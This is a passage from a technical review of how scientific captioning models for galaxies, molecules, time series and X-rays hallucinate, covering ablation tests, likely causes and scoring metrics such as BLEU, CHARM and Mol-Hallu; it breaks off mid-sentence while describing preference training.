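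Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. It beat radiologists and every frontier model they tested on held-out questions from the same benchmark. The wording of the questions and answer options evidently contained patterns that a person wouldn't notice.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This cut the microscopy set from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The 802 deleted questions were not necessarily all answerable from text, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions by luck. The filter also keeps the questions on which the models' usual answer is wrong, which may be why the new score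 is below chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

A captioning prompt usually reveals less about the answer than an exam question does, but a model can still appear to describe the data by stating what is typical. The equivalent control is to record how often each claim appears in captions written without the input, and to give little credit for claims that are both common in those captions and true of most objects.

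### When two inputs contain the same facts

Scientific prompts often include the same information twice. A molecule may come with a name and a SMILES string, and a time series with a table of values and a plot. Removing one may hardly worsen the description because the model still has the other.

In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 chest X-ray cases, with 14 yes-or-no questions each. They then swapped each X-ray for one from another study, usually of the same patient. When the prompt included the radiologist's written report, the swap changed 4.26% of the answers. Without the report, it changed 20.94%. If they had tested only with the report, the model would have seemed to hardly use the images.

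They also tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can change even when the answer doesn't. In an earlier run with the report present, only 4.7% of answers changed, but this difference moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials. A shift of 0.5 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 1.65. So the image had some influence that did not show in the answers. It is doubtful that this was the right influence, since answers changed no more often when the two studies had different labels for the finding than when they had the same label.

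The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' experiment on drug names, where removing the SMILES string reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much as masking the drug's name did. The small loss alone would not prove that the models couldn't read SMILES, because a model that recognises the name doesn't need the string.

The larger loss, which came from masking the name, suggests that the models read the string poorly, since the string still specified the compound completely. The pattern held for Llama and T5, which represent two common designs of language model. Some of the loss may instead come from unfamiliar wording, because the models had learned from questions that contained names. Retraining them on questions without names would help to separate the two causes. A run with neither name nor string would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the question alone.

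### Plots, printed numbers and invented values

Zhou and colleagues ran the most varied set of removal tests. Their models normally receive each time series both as text and as a line plot. Without the plot, most models' captions barely changed, and the numbers in them were sometimes more accurate. Replacing the line plot with more elaborate pictures of the same series didn't help.

The result doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that the models rely mainly on "textual priors" instead of the plot, because the text that remained after the plot was removed included the actual measurements. A model that ignored the plot and worked carefully from those numbers would produce a fully grounded caption. The test does show that the plot added little when the model already had the numbers.

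Zhou and colleagues had models caption plots with the values printed on them and plots with only the curve, then checked whether the statistics in the captions were within 5% of the truth. Printing the values raised accuracy on the maximum by about 31 percentage points for Qwen-VL and 30 for Idefics 2, but by almost nothing for Llama 3.2 Vision. Most of these models apparently read the printed digits more accurately than the height of the line.

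Supplying each form separately controls for redundancy. Zhou and colleagues did this with a simpler task, in which models had to pick the value at a given time in a series of six values.

| Model | Plot only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 38B | 46.7% | 33.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 46.7% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.7% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.3% | 46.7% | 34.7% |

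All four models did better with the plot alone than with the numbers alone, so they could evidently extract some information from a curve. Three of them did worse with both than with the plot alone. Each percentage comes from only 75 questions, so a gap of three or four points is meaningless, but the gains for InternVL3 and the losses for Gemini are much larger than that. Looking up one value is also very different from writing a paragraph, and a model that can read a plot when it has to may still fail to use it when writing a caption.

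Zhou and colleagues also examined attention maps for LLaVA 1.6, which they could do because its weights are open. These maps show how strongly the model weights each part of an image as it produces a word. The attention was diffuse and went mostly to axis labels and titles, with little on the line. This fits the other results, but it is weaker evidence because a heavily weighted region may not have affected the words. Removing the region and running the model again would test that directly.

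In one example, LLaVA 1.6 captioned a plot of a yearly index of agricultural inputs in El Salvador from 2009 to 2018, once with the numbers in the prompt and once without them. With the numbers, it correctly gave the peak as 102.48 but put it in 2018 instead of 2017, and it placed the 2014 dip in 2016. Without the numbers, it wrote that the index rose from 90.5 in 2009 to around 100 in 2010 and peaked in 2014. The value 90.5 does not occur in the series, and 2014 was the year of the dip. Both captions describe a general upward trend, so a reader without the plot would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

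### Small edits and the claims they should change

A small edit to the input can test a single claim in the caption, while removing or swapping the whole input tests the whole caption. The small edit works because anyone who understands the data can predict what should change. If a researcher replaces `[O-]` with `O` in the string for the GABA ion, "anion" should disappear from the caption and "amino acid" should stay. If the model still writes "anion", it did not get the word from the charge in the string.

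Time series can be edited just as cleanly. Reversing a series turns a rise into a fall but leaves the mean, minimum and maximum unchanged. Shuffling the values also preserves those statistics but destroys any trend. Zhou and colleagues use both edits to create wrong options in a multiple-choice task in which a model must pick the series that matches a caption. The same edits could test captions directly. If a caption is grounded in the data, reversing the series should change "rose" to "fell" in the new caption and leave the reported average the same.

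Images are harder to edit cleanly. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) cuts each image into small squares and shuffles them, which preserves local texture but breaks up the overall arrangement. A galaxy treated this way would keep its colours but lose its spiral arms, so a caption that still described the arms would be suspect. But the shuffled image would also be unlike any galaxy image the model had received before, so the objection about unusual inputs applies here too.

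Blacking out part of an X-ray can change a model's answer simply because the black box looks unnatural. Lotfinia and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing two runs. In one, they black out the area that a radiologist has marked as showing the finding. In the other, they black out an area of the same size elsewhere. If the answer changes equally often in both runs, the model is reacting to the box. The changes are evidence that the model was using the finding only if they occur more often when the marked area is covered.

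## Why models invent plausible detail

Blacking out or swapping an input can show that a caption doesn't depend on the data, but not why. Invented details tend to sound like ordinary astronomy or chemistry because a model that lacks a fact writes what its training made probable. That doesn't explain why the model lacks the fact, or why it makes a claim anyway. Researchers have blamed the encoder, the projector, the content of the training texts, the models that wrote those texts, and the effect of fine-tuning on the language model, and each explanation calls for a different repair.

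### The encoder discards the fact

Suppose a caption $Y$ depends on the input $X$ only through the encoder's summary $e$. Then for any fact $F$ about the input, such as whether a galaxy is merging,

$$I(F;Y) \le I(F;e) \le I(F;X)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. If one galaxy in ten is merging, the uncertainty about mergers is about 0.47 bits. An encoder whose numbers reveal only 0.1 bits of that sets a limit for everything after it.

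Zaman and colleagues suspect that the general-purpose encoder CLIP limits AstroLLaVA, because the model scored barely higher than two unadapted models that use the same encoder. But their score measures how similar a description is to the name of the galaxy's type plus a few descriptive words, so it might hardly have changed even if the descriptions had improved.

A more direct test is to train a small classifier on the encoder's output alone. If the classifier can recover the fact, the encoder kept it. Koblischke and colleagues report that, for ten galaxy types, such a classifier was right 71.4% of the time with a general-purpose encoder and 89.6% with Zoobot, which learned from Galaxy Zoo votes. The general-purpose encoder was not CLIP, so this result supports the suspicion about AstroLLaVA but does not confirm it.

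The evidence from molecules is harder to interpret. When Park and colleagues compared strings, graphs and shapes, they also asked the models for computed properties. The table gives the errors, with the energies converted to electronvolts (eV).

| Property | String | Graph | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogP, preference for oil over water | 1.31 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Polar surface area, in square ångströms | 38.43 | 20.13 | 16.98 |
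| Gap between two electron energy levels, in eV | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Total energy, in eV | 5,600 | 6,100 | 1,100 |

Park and colleagues conclude that each form adds information that the others do not fully capture, and that spatial information is critical for the two energies. The size of the errors in the last row suggests another explanation. A single carbon atom contributes roughly 1,000 eV to a molecule's total energy, while changing the molecule's shape usually changes that energy by a few eV at most. An error of 5,600 eV is equivalent to miscounting the carbons by five or six, even though the string lists every atom. This kind of polar surface area also depends only on the atoms and bonds, yet the model that received shapes estimated it best.

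So the model given strings probably had most of the information it needed but failed to extract it. The graph and shape models had pre-trained encoders that did part of the extraction, while the string model received its input as plain tokens. An encoder can cause hallucinations by discarding facts or prevent them by making facts easier to use.

### The projector had too few examples

Even if the encoder keeps a fact, the projector has to learn to pass it on. İnce and colleagues varied the number of training examples while keeping the encoder and language model fixed. The table gives their results for galaxies with the middle-sized encoder. The score, CIDEr, measures the overlap in word sequences between a caption and the reference texts, with more weight on sequences that are rare in the dataset.

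| Training examples | Projector trained from scratch | Projector with the hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61 | 220 |
| 128 | 183 | 267 |
| 512 | 238 | 318 |
| 2,048 | 267 | 328 |
| 4,344 | 302 | 350 |

The projector has millions of adjustable numbers, so many different settings will reproduce 32 captions but lead to different descriptions of the next galaxy. With a poor setting, the projector can turn a galaxy into numbers that the language model processes like words from an unrelated subject. That may be how "histological changes" entered a galaxy caption after 128 examples. Another version, also with 128 examples, described a galaxy as "more comfortable". For one motion recording, the projector trained from scratch led to the output "None, None, None, None."

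İnce and colleagues found further signs that the projector was at fault. They measured how closely the arrangement of examples in the encoder's output resembled that of the matching texts. The resemblance was good at first, fell when the pre-trained projector processed the data, and partly recovered as they adapted and fine-tuned the projector. If the encoder had been the main problem, the resemblance should have been poor from the start.

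CIDEr also rises when a model learns the dataset's usual phrasing, so the improvement with more examples is not purely an improvement in accuracy. Park and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 on molecule captions show how large that effect can be. GPT-4's score on BLEU, another measure based on shared word sequences, rose from 0.8 to 27.0 when the prompt included worked examples, with no change to the model itself. A useful control for the galaxy experiment would be to train a model on captions shuffled among the galaxies. That model could learn the phrasing but not how to read the images, so only the amount by which the original model outscored it would reflect reading the images.

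For molecules, more data did not reliably help a projector trained from scratch. Its BLEU score was 10.9 with 2,048 examples, 8.4 with 8,192 and 11.5 with all 26,407. İnce and colleagues also took a projector they had already trained on other kinds of data and fine-tuned it on the same molecules. Its scores at those three sizes were 13.4, 19.3 and 22.6. Each score comes from a single run, but the 11.1-point gap with all the molecules is wide. The projector's earlier training mattered at least as much as the number of molecules.

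### The training texts contain facts that the input does not

A model with a good encoder and a well-trained projector can still learn to invent details. If the reference texts name the plant that a compound comes from, training rewards the model for naming a plant and never for writing "source unknown". When the compound's structure doesn't determine the source, the model learns to favour common sources of that kind of compound.

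İnce and colleagues print an example. The reference text describes a proanthocyanidin, a type of plant compound, found in *Cinnamomum cassia*, a species of cinnamon. All four versions of their system named a plant:

- The version with the hypernetwork wrote *Cinnamomum aromaticum*, another name for the correct species, but called the molecule a cinnamaldehyde.
- The version that fine-tuned an already trained projector wrote that the compound came from pine bark.
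- The version with a projector trained from scratch named *Pterocarpus spinosus* and mentioned traditional medicine.
- A version that made a smaller adjustment to the trained projector named aloe vera and added that people use it to treat haemorrhoids.

Pine is a sensible guess, because pine bark is a well-known source of proanthocyanidins. Even the correct answer, cinnamon, is weak evidence that the model identified the molecule. Cinnamaldehyde gives cinnamon its flavour, so a model that mistook the molecule for cinnamaldehyde would probably name cinnamon too.

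Captions written for the public can also include facts that the image doesn't show. One caption in Zaman and colleagues' training data accompanies the first image of a black hole, in the galaxy M87. It mentions that the network of telescopes has expanded since 2019, which the picture can't show. Zaman and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write questions and answers from such captions, without the images. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer questions about a picture even when the picture may not contain the answer. This matters less for M87, which a model may recognise, than for an obscure galaxy in a survey.

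Researchers sometimes request unsupported detail in their prompts. Koblischke and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to mention features only if they were present, but in the same prompt they requested "astrophysical interpretations". In two of the three captions they print, the model attributes a galaxy's appearance to secular evolution, which is a claim about its history.

None of this measures how many hallucinations the habit causes. To find out, one could delete every statement about natural sources from the molecule descriptions and retrain with the same encoder and the same molecules. If the new model stopped naming plants, the deleted statements were responsible. Adding more of the original descriptions should make the model name plants more consistently without making it right about compounds it can't identify.

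### Another model wrote the training labels

Reference texts can also be false. Researchers often lack captions for their data and ask a language model to write them, and the next model then trains on its mistakes. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, call this a "self-supervision trap" in work on time series. Researchers usually have a language model read a series and describe it, although reading series is the skill the new model is supposed to learn. The paper's example is Time-MQA, a dataset of about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs made by prompting a language model with real series.

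The problem grows with the number of variables. A recording with $K$ variables has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs that might be related, or 10 for five variables and 1,225 for fifty. A model that misreads single series is unlikely to describe all those relationships correctly, and people would find it difficult too.

Feng and colleagues also write that the data "can never teach more than the labeler already knows", which is too strong because a new model can avoid the labelling model's errors if they are random. Suppose the labelling model gets one galaxy in five wrong at random. A new model trained on those labels should learn to give "barred" a probability of about 0.8 for a barred galaxy. If it always picks the most probable word, it will be right every time. But if the labelling model calls every galaxy with a long, bright core barred, the mistake is consistent and the new model will learn it.

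AION-Search, a search engine that matches images with text, fits this account. Koblischke and colleagues trained it on GPT-4.1-mini's captions and used it to assign 796 galaxies to ten types. Like GPT-4.1-mini, it assigned far too many to the barred spirals. But it was right 53.3% of the time, against 50.8% for GPT-4.1-mini's own captions, a difference of about 20 galaxies, so the captions' accuracy did not strictly limit the engine's.

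A small classifier reached 84.1% using AION-Search's own image summaries, so the encoder can't explain most of these errors. The summaries contained the information, but the captions had trained the system to connect it poorly with words. Some of the gap may also come from the names of the types, since Koblischke and colleagues note that search results vary with the wording of a query.

Feng and colleagues address this problem by using ordinary code to calculate statistics from real measurements and a language model only to put them into sentences. Similarly, İnce and colleagues had volunteers inspect galaxy images and a language model put their answers into words. In both cases the language model can still misstate a fact, but it no longer has to interpret the data. The approach is easiest to apply to averages and correlations, which have exact formulas. No equally exact formula exists for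 identifying a galaxy merger, so those facts have to come from people or from another fallible model.

Retraining on the same images, with captions based on volunteers' votes instead of GPT-4.1-mini's captions, would separate this cause from the others. If the model inherited its excess of bars from GPT-4.1-mini's captions, the excess should disappear.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

The last explanation is fine-tuning on facts that the model hasn't already learned. Fine-tuning only has to bring out facts already stored in the model's weights, but when a training text contains a new fact, it rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for. The model might then do the same when answering other questions.

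In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) credit Ghosal and colleagues (2024) with showing that fine-tuning on new knowledge increases hallucination. They also cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024) as evidence that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts.

*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) looked for the effect by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on answers from a larger model, which presumably knew more. The table gives the results on 17,524 test questions after one pass through the training data.

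| Source of the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of the same size | 7,205 | 675 | 9,644 |
| A larger model | 8,390 | 1,168 | 7,966 |

Training on the larger model's answers made the small model attempt 1,678 more questions. It gave 1,185 more correct answers and 493 more wrong ones, so it became more useful but also more prone to invention. The comparison is not decisive, because the number of wrong answers from the model trained on same-size data ranged from 426 to 1,072 over five passes.

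*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests the mechanism more directly by first establishing what the model knows. The researchers ask the model each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen worked examples each time, and use the results to classify the fact. They can then train the model on unknown facts and track how quickly it learns them and how much it hallucinates. Their remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher during further training.

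Abu Ahmad and colleagues examined finished scientific models instead. They asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, from silver nanoparticles to the gig economy, and then to give references. The models included seven pairs of a general-purpose model and a version of it fine-tuned on scientific material. One score measured the share of claims that a survey paper on the concept supported, with a penalty for short answers. The fine-tuned version's median score was 0.03 to 0.08 lower in five pairs and barely different in the other two. The median was 0.667 across all the general-purpose models and 0.632 across all the scientific ones.

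That result is only weak evidence against scientific fine-tuning, because the score is unreliable. When people checked a sample of the claims, their judgements agreed with the score at only 0.05, where 0 is chance. A second score, based on web searches, agreed with them at 0.27, perhaps partly because the annotators had used the same search results. Abu Ahmad and colleagues calculated this second score for three pairs of models, and the scientific version did better in one pair, worse in another and almost the same in the third.

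The results for references are more consistent, with the scientific versions averaging lower scores in all seven pairs. The automatic check correctly judged 90% of a sample of 115 references. But short lists also lower the score, and one scientific model gave an average of 2.1 references where its general-purpose partner gave 5.1.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that scientific models write more assertively but are less certain, as measured by the probabilities they give their own words. That holds for the two groups as a whole, but in three of the seven pairs the scientific version was more certain.

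The study cannot establish why this happened, because the developers used different training methods and nobody sorted the training facts into those the models already knew and those that were new to them. The models also wrote from memory, with no molecule or image to describe.

A language model can hallucinate without being fine-tuned. İnce and colleagues kept theirs frozen, and it still hallucinated histological changes and a four-ringed GABA ion. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning in systems that use it, such as AstroLLaVA, the natural comparison is a copy with the same encoder and training data in which only the projector is trained.

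### Perception or reasoning

A false claim can come from misreading the data or from drawing a bad conclusion from a correct reading. One of İnce and colleagues' captions is an example of misreading. The recording came from someone walking, but their fine-tuned projector version described minimal rotation in the gyroscope data and minimal movement in the accelerometer data, "consistent with a stationary device". The conclusion follows logically from that incorrect description. Better reasoning would not have fixed the mistake, and might have produced a longer and more convincing argument for it.

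The SensorCaps text that infers "standing" from steady readings has the opposite fault, which a better encoder would not fix.

One can test whether a model misread the raw data by giving it a correct written account of the readings instead and asking for the same conclusion. If it now succeeds, it had misread the data. If it still fails, the problem is in its reasoning or its knowledge of the subject.

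The caption that gave the GABA ion four rings is harder to explain, because the language model received the SMILES string as text, so the encoder cannot have removed the information that the ion has no rings. A follow-up test could ask the model whether the string contains any ring markers. A wrong answer would suggest that the model can't read the notation, while a right answer would mean that it could read the string but hadn't used it when writing the caption.

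## Checking descriptions of molecules

A chemist can spot the invented rings in one caption of the GABA ion, but the ChEBI-20 test set contains 3,300 molecules, and every new model writes a new caption for each. Researchers therefore use programs to score captions. The oldest programs count the words a caption shares with a reference text. Newer programs compare the substances and roles the two texts name, compare whole claims, or use the molecule's structure to calculate whether a claim is true.

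### Scores that count shared words

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of a caption also occurs in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the caption's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally equal, so the exponential is the geometric mean of these shares. BLEU-2 uses runs of up to two words, and BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four. $BP$ lowers the score of captions shorter than the reference.

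ROUGE-N works in the other direction and measures the share of the reference's runs of $N$ words that occur in the caption. METEOR combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of single words:

$$\text{METEOR} = (1 - \text{penalty}) \cdot \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}$$

It also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and the penalty grows when the matching words are in a different order.

None of these scores gives "tetracyclic" more weight than "as". That matters for molecules because ChEBI's descriptions repeat a few stock phrases. If a caption and its reference both include "It has a role as a", the caption gains six matching words and three matching four-word runs, even if the caption then names the wrong role.

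The table compares three descriptions of the GABA ion with ChEBI's reference text. The first two are outputs from İnce and colleagues, and the third is a true sentence in ordinary words. The scoring counts each hyphenated name as one word and ignores capitals and punctuation, so software that splits words differently would give somewhat different scores.

| Description | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 |
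|---|---|---|---|
| The caption that calls the ion a tetracyclic compound | 37 | 25 | 45 |
| The caption that calls it a glucuronic acid derivative | 55 | 41 | 65 |
| "This is GABA after losing one proton, which leaves it with a negative charge." | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The tetracyclic caption and the reference each have 40 words, of which 18 match. Fourteen of the matching words are in the stock phrases "The molecule is a", "It has a role as a" and "It derives from a". Of the other four, three are "a" or "of", and only "metabolite" has any chemical content. All five matching four-word sequences are in the stock phrases.

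The glucuronic acid caption scores higher because it uses more of ChEBI's phrasing, although it describes the wrong compound. The true sentence shares no two consecutive words with the reference, so its BLEU scores are zero.

### Counting the things a caption names

One remedy is to ignore the stock phrases and check only the things that a caption names. Rohrbach and colleagues did this for everyday photographs in 2018 with a score called CHAIR:

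$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{number of mentioned objects}}$$

The program searches the caption for words from a fixed list of objects and their synonyms. It then compares the objects it finds with those that people have labelled in the image or mentioned in their own captions.

Because CHAIR uses a fixed list of objects, it is much less reliable for objects that aren't on the list. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on captions in which one object had been replaced with a similar one, such as a bus with a car. CHAIR identified the false object in 79% of captions when the objects came from its list, but in only 14% of captions in a set that included many other objects.

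Their own score, ALOHa, uses a language model to extract the objects. ALOHa then pairs them with objects from the reference captions by similarity of meaning, and the worst match determines the caption's score. It did worse than CHAIR on the first set, at 40%, and better on the second, at 45%.

Judging errors by similarity of meaning suits descriptions of photographs, where calling a dog a wolf is a smaller mistake than calling it a potato. It would need care in chemistry, because a sulfonate and a sulfonamide have similar names and may occur in similar sentences but are different groups that behave differently.

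Park and colleagues adapted CHAIR to molecules. Their program first runs BERN2, a tool that finds biomedical terms in text, and keeps the terms to which BERN2 assigns a confidence of at least 0.9. It then computes two error rates:

$$\text{CHARM} = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated entities}\}|}{|\{\text{all mentioned entities}\}|}$$

$$\text{RCHARM} = \frac{|\{\text{reference entities not mentioned}\}|}{|\{\text{all reference entities}\}|}$$

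CHARM is one minus precision, and RCHARM, which measures omission, is one minus recall. Lower is better for both.

The tetracyclic caption contains six distinct terms: a tetracyclic compound, a substituted cyclohexene, a diol, a dione, a plant metabolite and a polyphenol. None of them appears in the reference text, so CHARM is 6/6, or 100%, if every term missing from the reference counts as a hallucination. If only false terms count, CHARM is 5/6, or 83%, because "plant metabolite" is correct. None of the reference's terms (the anion, the carboxy group, GABA, human metabolite and butyrate) appears in the caption, so RCHARM is 100%. These counts are based on terms picked out by hand, and BERN2 might miss "plant metabolite" or split the long names differently.

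Either way, a caption that scored 37 on BLEU-2 does badly on CHARM. But CHARM checks only names, not the relations between them. For example, the hypernetwork version of İnce and colleagues' system called the ion "a conjugate acid" of GABA, when it is the conjugate base. CHARM would still count the mention of GABA as correct, because GABA is the right entity.

The table gives the molecule captioning results that Park and colleagues published in 2026, but the general-purpose models in it date from 2023 and 2024. LLaMo and CoLLaMo, the group's own models, had specialised training on molecules.

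| Model | BLEU | CHARM | RCHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4 with worked examples | 27.0 | 77.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 31.1 | 74.0 | 75.1 |
| o1-mini | 1.8 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| o1-mini with worked examples | 27.2 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaMo | 38.9 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| CoLLaMo | 44.5 | 58.5 | 59.9 |

CoLLaMo did best, but more than half the entities in its captions still counted as hallucinated. The rates for models without worked examples probably overstate their errors. GPT-4o had a CHARM of 99%, but many of its terms were probably true and missing from the short reference texts. Otherwise, it would have got almost every group and compound wrong, including the simplest ones.

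Worked examples lowered GPT-4o's rate by 25 points. They may have helped it interpret structures, but they also showed it which kinds of terms ChEBI's descriptions contain. CHARM ranks the eight entries almost exactly as BLEU does, so it adds little to this comparison, but unlike BLEU, it identifies the terms a chemist should check.

### Mol-Hallu

Li and colleagues combine entities and ordinary words in a score called Mol-Hallu, on which higher is better. They designed it for answers to questions about molecules. Their program finds entities by looking them up in a list of 97,219 chemical terms, most of which a language model extracted and labelled. An entity earns full credit if it occurs in the correct answer. Otherwise it can earn partial credit from the molecule's general description:

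$$w(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(e_j \in \bar{T})$$

The credit is the share of the entities in question, $e_1$ to $e_n$, that appear in $\bar{T}$, the set of entities in the description. This addition is sensible because a true fact no longer counts as an error just because the short answer omits it.

The program calculates this credit for runs of one to four words and takes the geometric mean, $\bar{P}_e$. It calculates a similar score, $\bar{P}_\varnothing$, for words that are not entities. It then combines them:

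$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}, \qquad P = \gamma \bar{P}_\varnothing + (1-\gamma)\bar{P}_e$$

$N_{\text{wrong}}$ and $N_{\text{total}}$ are the numbers of wrong entities and of all entities. The final score combines this precision with a recall $R$, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced:

$$\text{Mol-Hallu} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

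Li and colleagues describe the result as an exponential penalty on hallucination, which would multiply the score by the same factor for each additional error. To compare that with the formula, suppose that an answer has four entities and that all its ordinary words match the reference, so $\bar{P}_\varnothing = 1$. The score then depends on how quickly $\bar{P}_e$ falls with each error. $\bar{P}_e$ might equal the fraction of entities that are correct, or a single error might reduce it almost to zero, since a geometric mean is close to zero when any of its parts is.

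| Wrong entities out of 4 | Weight $\gamma$ | $P$ if $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that are right | $P$ if one error makes $\bar{P}_e$ zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither pattern is exponential. In the milder case, if $x$ is the share of wrong entities, the formula simplifies to

$$P = (1-\sqrt{x}) + \sqrt{x}\,(1-x) = 1 - x^{3/2}$$

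The first error lowers $P$ the least, and the last lowers it the most. After one error in four entities, $P$ is 0.88, while the fraction of correct entities is 0.75, so Mol-Hallu is more lenient. In the harsher case, the first error halves the precision, but later errors do not reduce it by a constant factor.

If every entity is right, $\gamma$ is 1 and $P$ equals $\bar{P}_\varnothing$, so the precision depends only on the ordinary words. An answer with perfect chemistry but unusual phrasing would therefore lose marks for its phrasing, which is the fault in BLEU that the score was meant to fix. If an answer names no entities, the fraction is 0/0 and the formula is undefined.

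The printed examples are also uneven. One answer classified a compound as a carboxylic acid instead of a benzamide. Its Mol-Hallu score was 1.6%, while its BLEU scores averaged 83.8%. In another example, the correct answer was that a compound might react with nucleophiles and bases because of its ketone and lactone groups. The scored answer replaced all four terms, giving "reactivity towards aromaticity and methoxy" because of "solubility and reactivity groups".

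All four entities in that second answer are wrong, so its precision should be near zero, yet its Mol-Hallu score is 66.1%. The program may have counted other phrases as correct entities, or given partial credit for some of the wrong ones. Li and colleagues also report an average of 92.2% for BLEU-2 and BLEU-4, but an ordinary word count gives about 57%. Word overlap still gives this sentence too high a score, but by less than the printed comparison suggests.

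A model's Mol-Hallu score can differ sharply from its word-overlap score. The table shows some of the results Li and colleagues published in 2025 for answers to PubChemQA questions.

| Model | BLEU-2 | Mol-Hallu |
|---|---|---|
| MolT5-small | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| MolT5-base | 50.2 | 44.7 |
| MolT5-large | 49.6 | 60.1 |
| T5-base | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3 | 62.2 |
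| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.1 | 46.7 |

The three sizes of MolT5 have nearly identical BLEU scores, but the middle one does about 15 points worse on Mol-Hallu. Li and colleagues conclude that the middle model hallucinates much more. They may be right, but it is odd that the smaller and larger versions, and an ordinary T5 of similar size, all avoid the problem. A fault in one training run or in the scoring could produce the same pattern. Repeating the training and having a chemist count the errors in a sample of descriptions would help to distinguish these explanations.

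They also conclude that training models to reason increases hallucination, because DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on Mol-Hallu than DeepSeek-V3, as did the reasoning models in similar pairs from OpenAI and Alibaba. But the reasoning model in each pair also had a lower BLEU score. Mol-Hallu includes ordinary words, so some of the drop may come from longer or differently worded answers.

### Comparing claims with an entailment model

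Scores based on entities can't detect a reversed relation such as conjugate acid for conjugate base, because they never look at a whole claim. Gkoumas and Liakata compare claims using an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3 8B, splits the caption and the reference into simple claims.
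2. The entailment model compares every claim in one text with every claim in the other.
3. The program picks one value for each claim and averages the results.

With $L$ claims in the caption and $N$ in the reference, the scores are

$$\text{Hallucination} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \min_i C_{j,i}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j E_{i,j}$$

$C_{j,i}$ is the probability that the caption's claim $j$ contradicts the reference's claim $i$. $E_{i,j}$ is the probability that the reference's claim $i$ follows from the caption's claim $j$.

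Coverage was low, as it should be, for a caption that only called a molecule a nutrient when the reference also made several other claims. The caption scored 0.14 for coverage and 0 for hallucination.

The hallucination score has a serious weakness because it takes the minimum contradiction probability across the reference claims. A false claim might contradict two reference claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 but be unrelated to a third, which gives 0.02. The minimum is 0.02, so the false claim passes. Adding reference claims can lower the score but never raise it.

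In one printed example of this effect, the reference describes an antimicrobial molecule in the antifungal class, and the caption describes an antiviral that treats hepatitis C. The hallucination score is only 0.02, even though the reference mentions neither the virus nor the treatment. When the reference makes just one claim, that the molecule blocks orexin receptors, the caption "anti viral" scores 0.75.

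The tetracyclic caption would probably pass as well. Having four rings contradicts several of the reference's claims but not "human metabolite", and one uncontradicted claim is enough to pass. Gkoumas and Liakata report low hallucination for every model they compared and suggest that the narrow subject matter made factual captions easier to produce. The minimum may also explain part of the low hallucination.

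A small change would bring the score closer to their own definition of hallucination, which is information absent from the reference. Each claim in the caption could score 1 minus the highest probability that any reference claim supports it. The antiviral claims would then score high. True claims that the reference omits would too, so the revised score would need fuller reference texts.

Gkoumas and Liakata also tested whether splitting texts into claims helps. They compared the coverage scores of captions from their best model with those from Meditron, a medical language model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Comparing single claims separated the two models' captions better than comparing sentences or whole texts, with a divergence of 0.54 against 0.12 to 0.17. But the test assumes that their own model's captions are better, so it can't show that the method agrees with chemists.

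### Training on masked names and swapped entities

Li and colleagues also used their list of entities to train models to hallucinate less. Their earlier experiment with masked drug names had shown that models relied more on the names than on the SMILES strings, so the researchers first replaced each name in the training questions with "this molecule" and fine-tuned the model on the correct answers.

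The second step is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Li and colleagues took 2,000 questions at random and used the reference answer as the better one. They made worse answers by replacing some of its entities with others from the list, and by sampling four answers from the model at a setting that makes its choices more random. The training minimises

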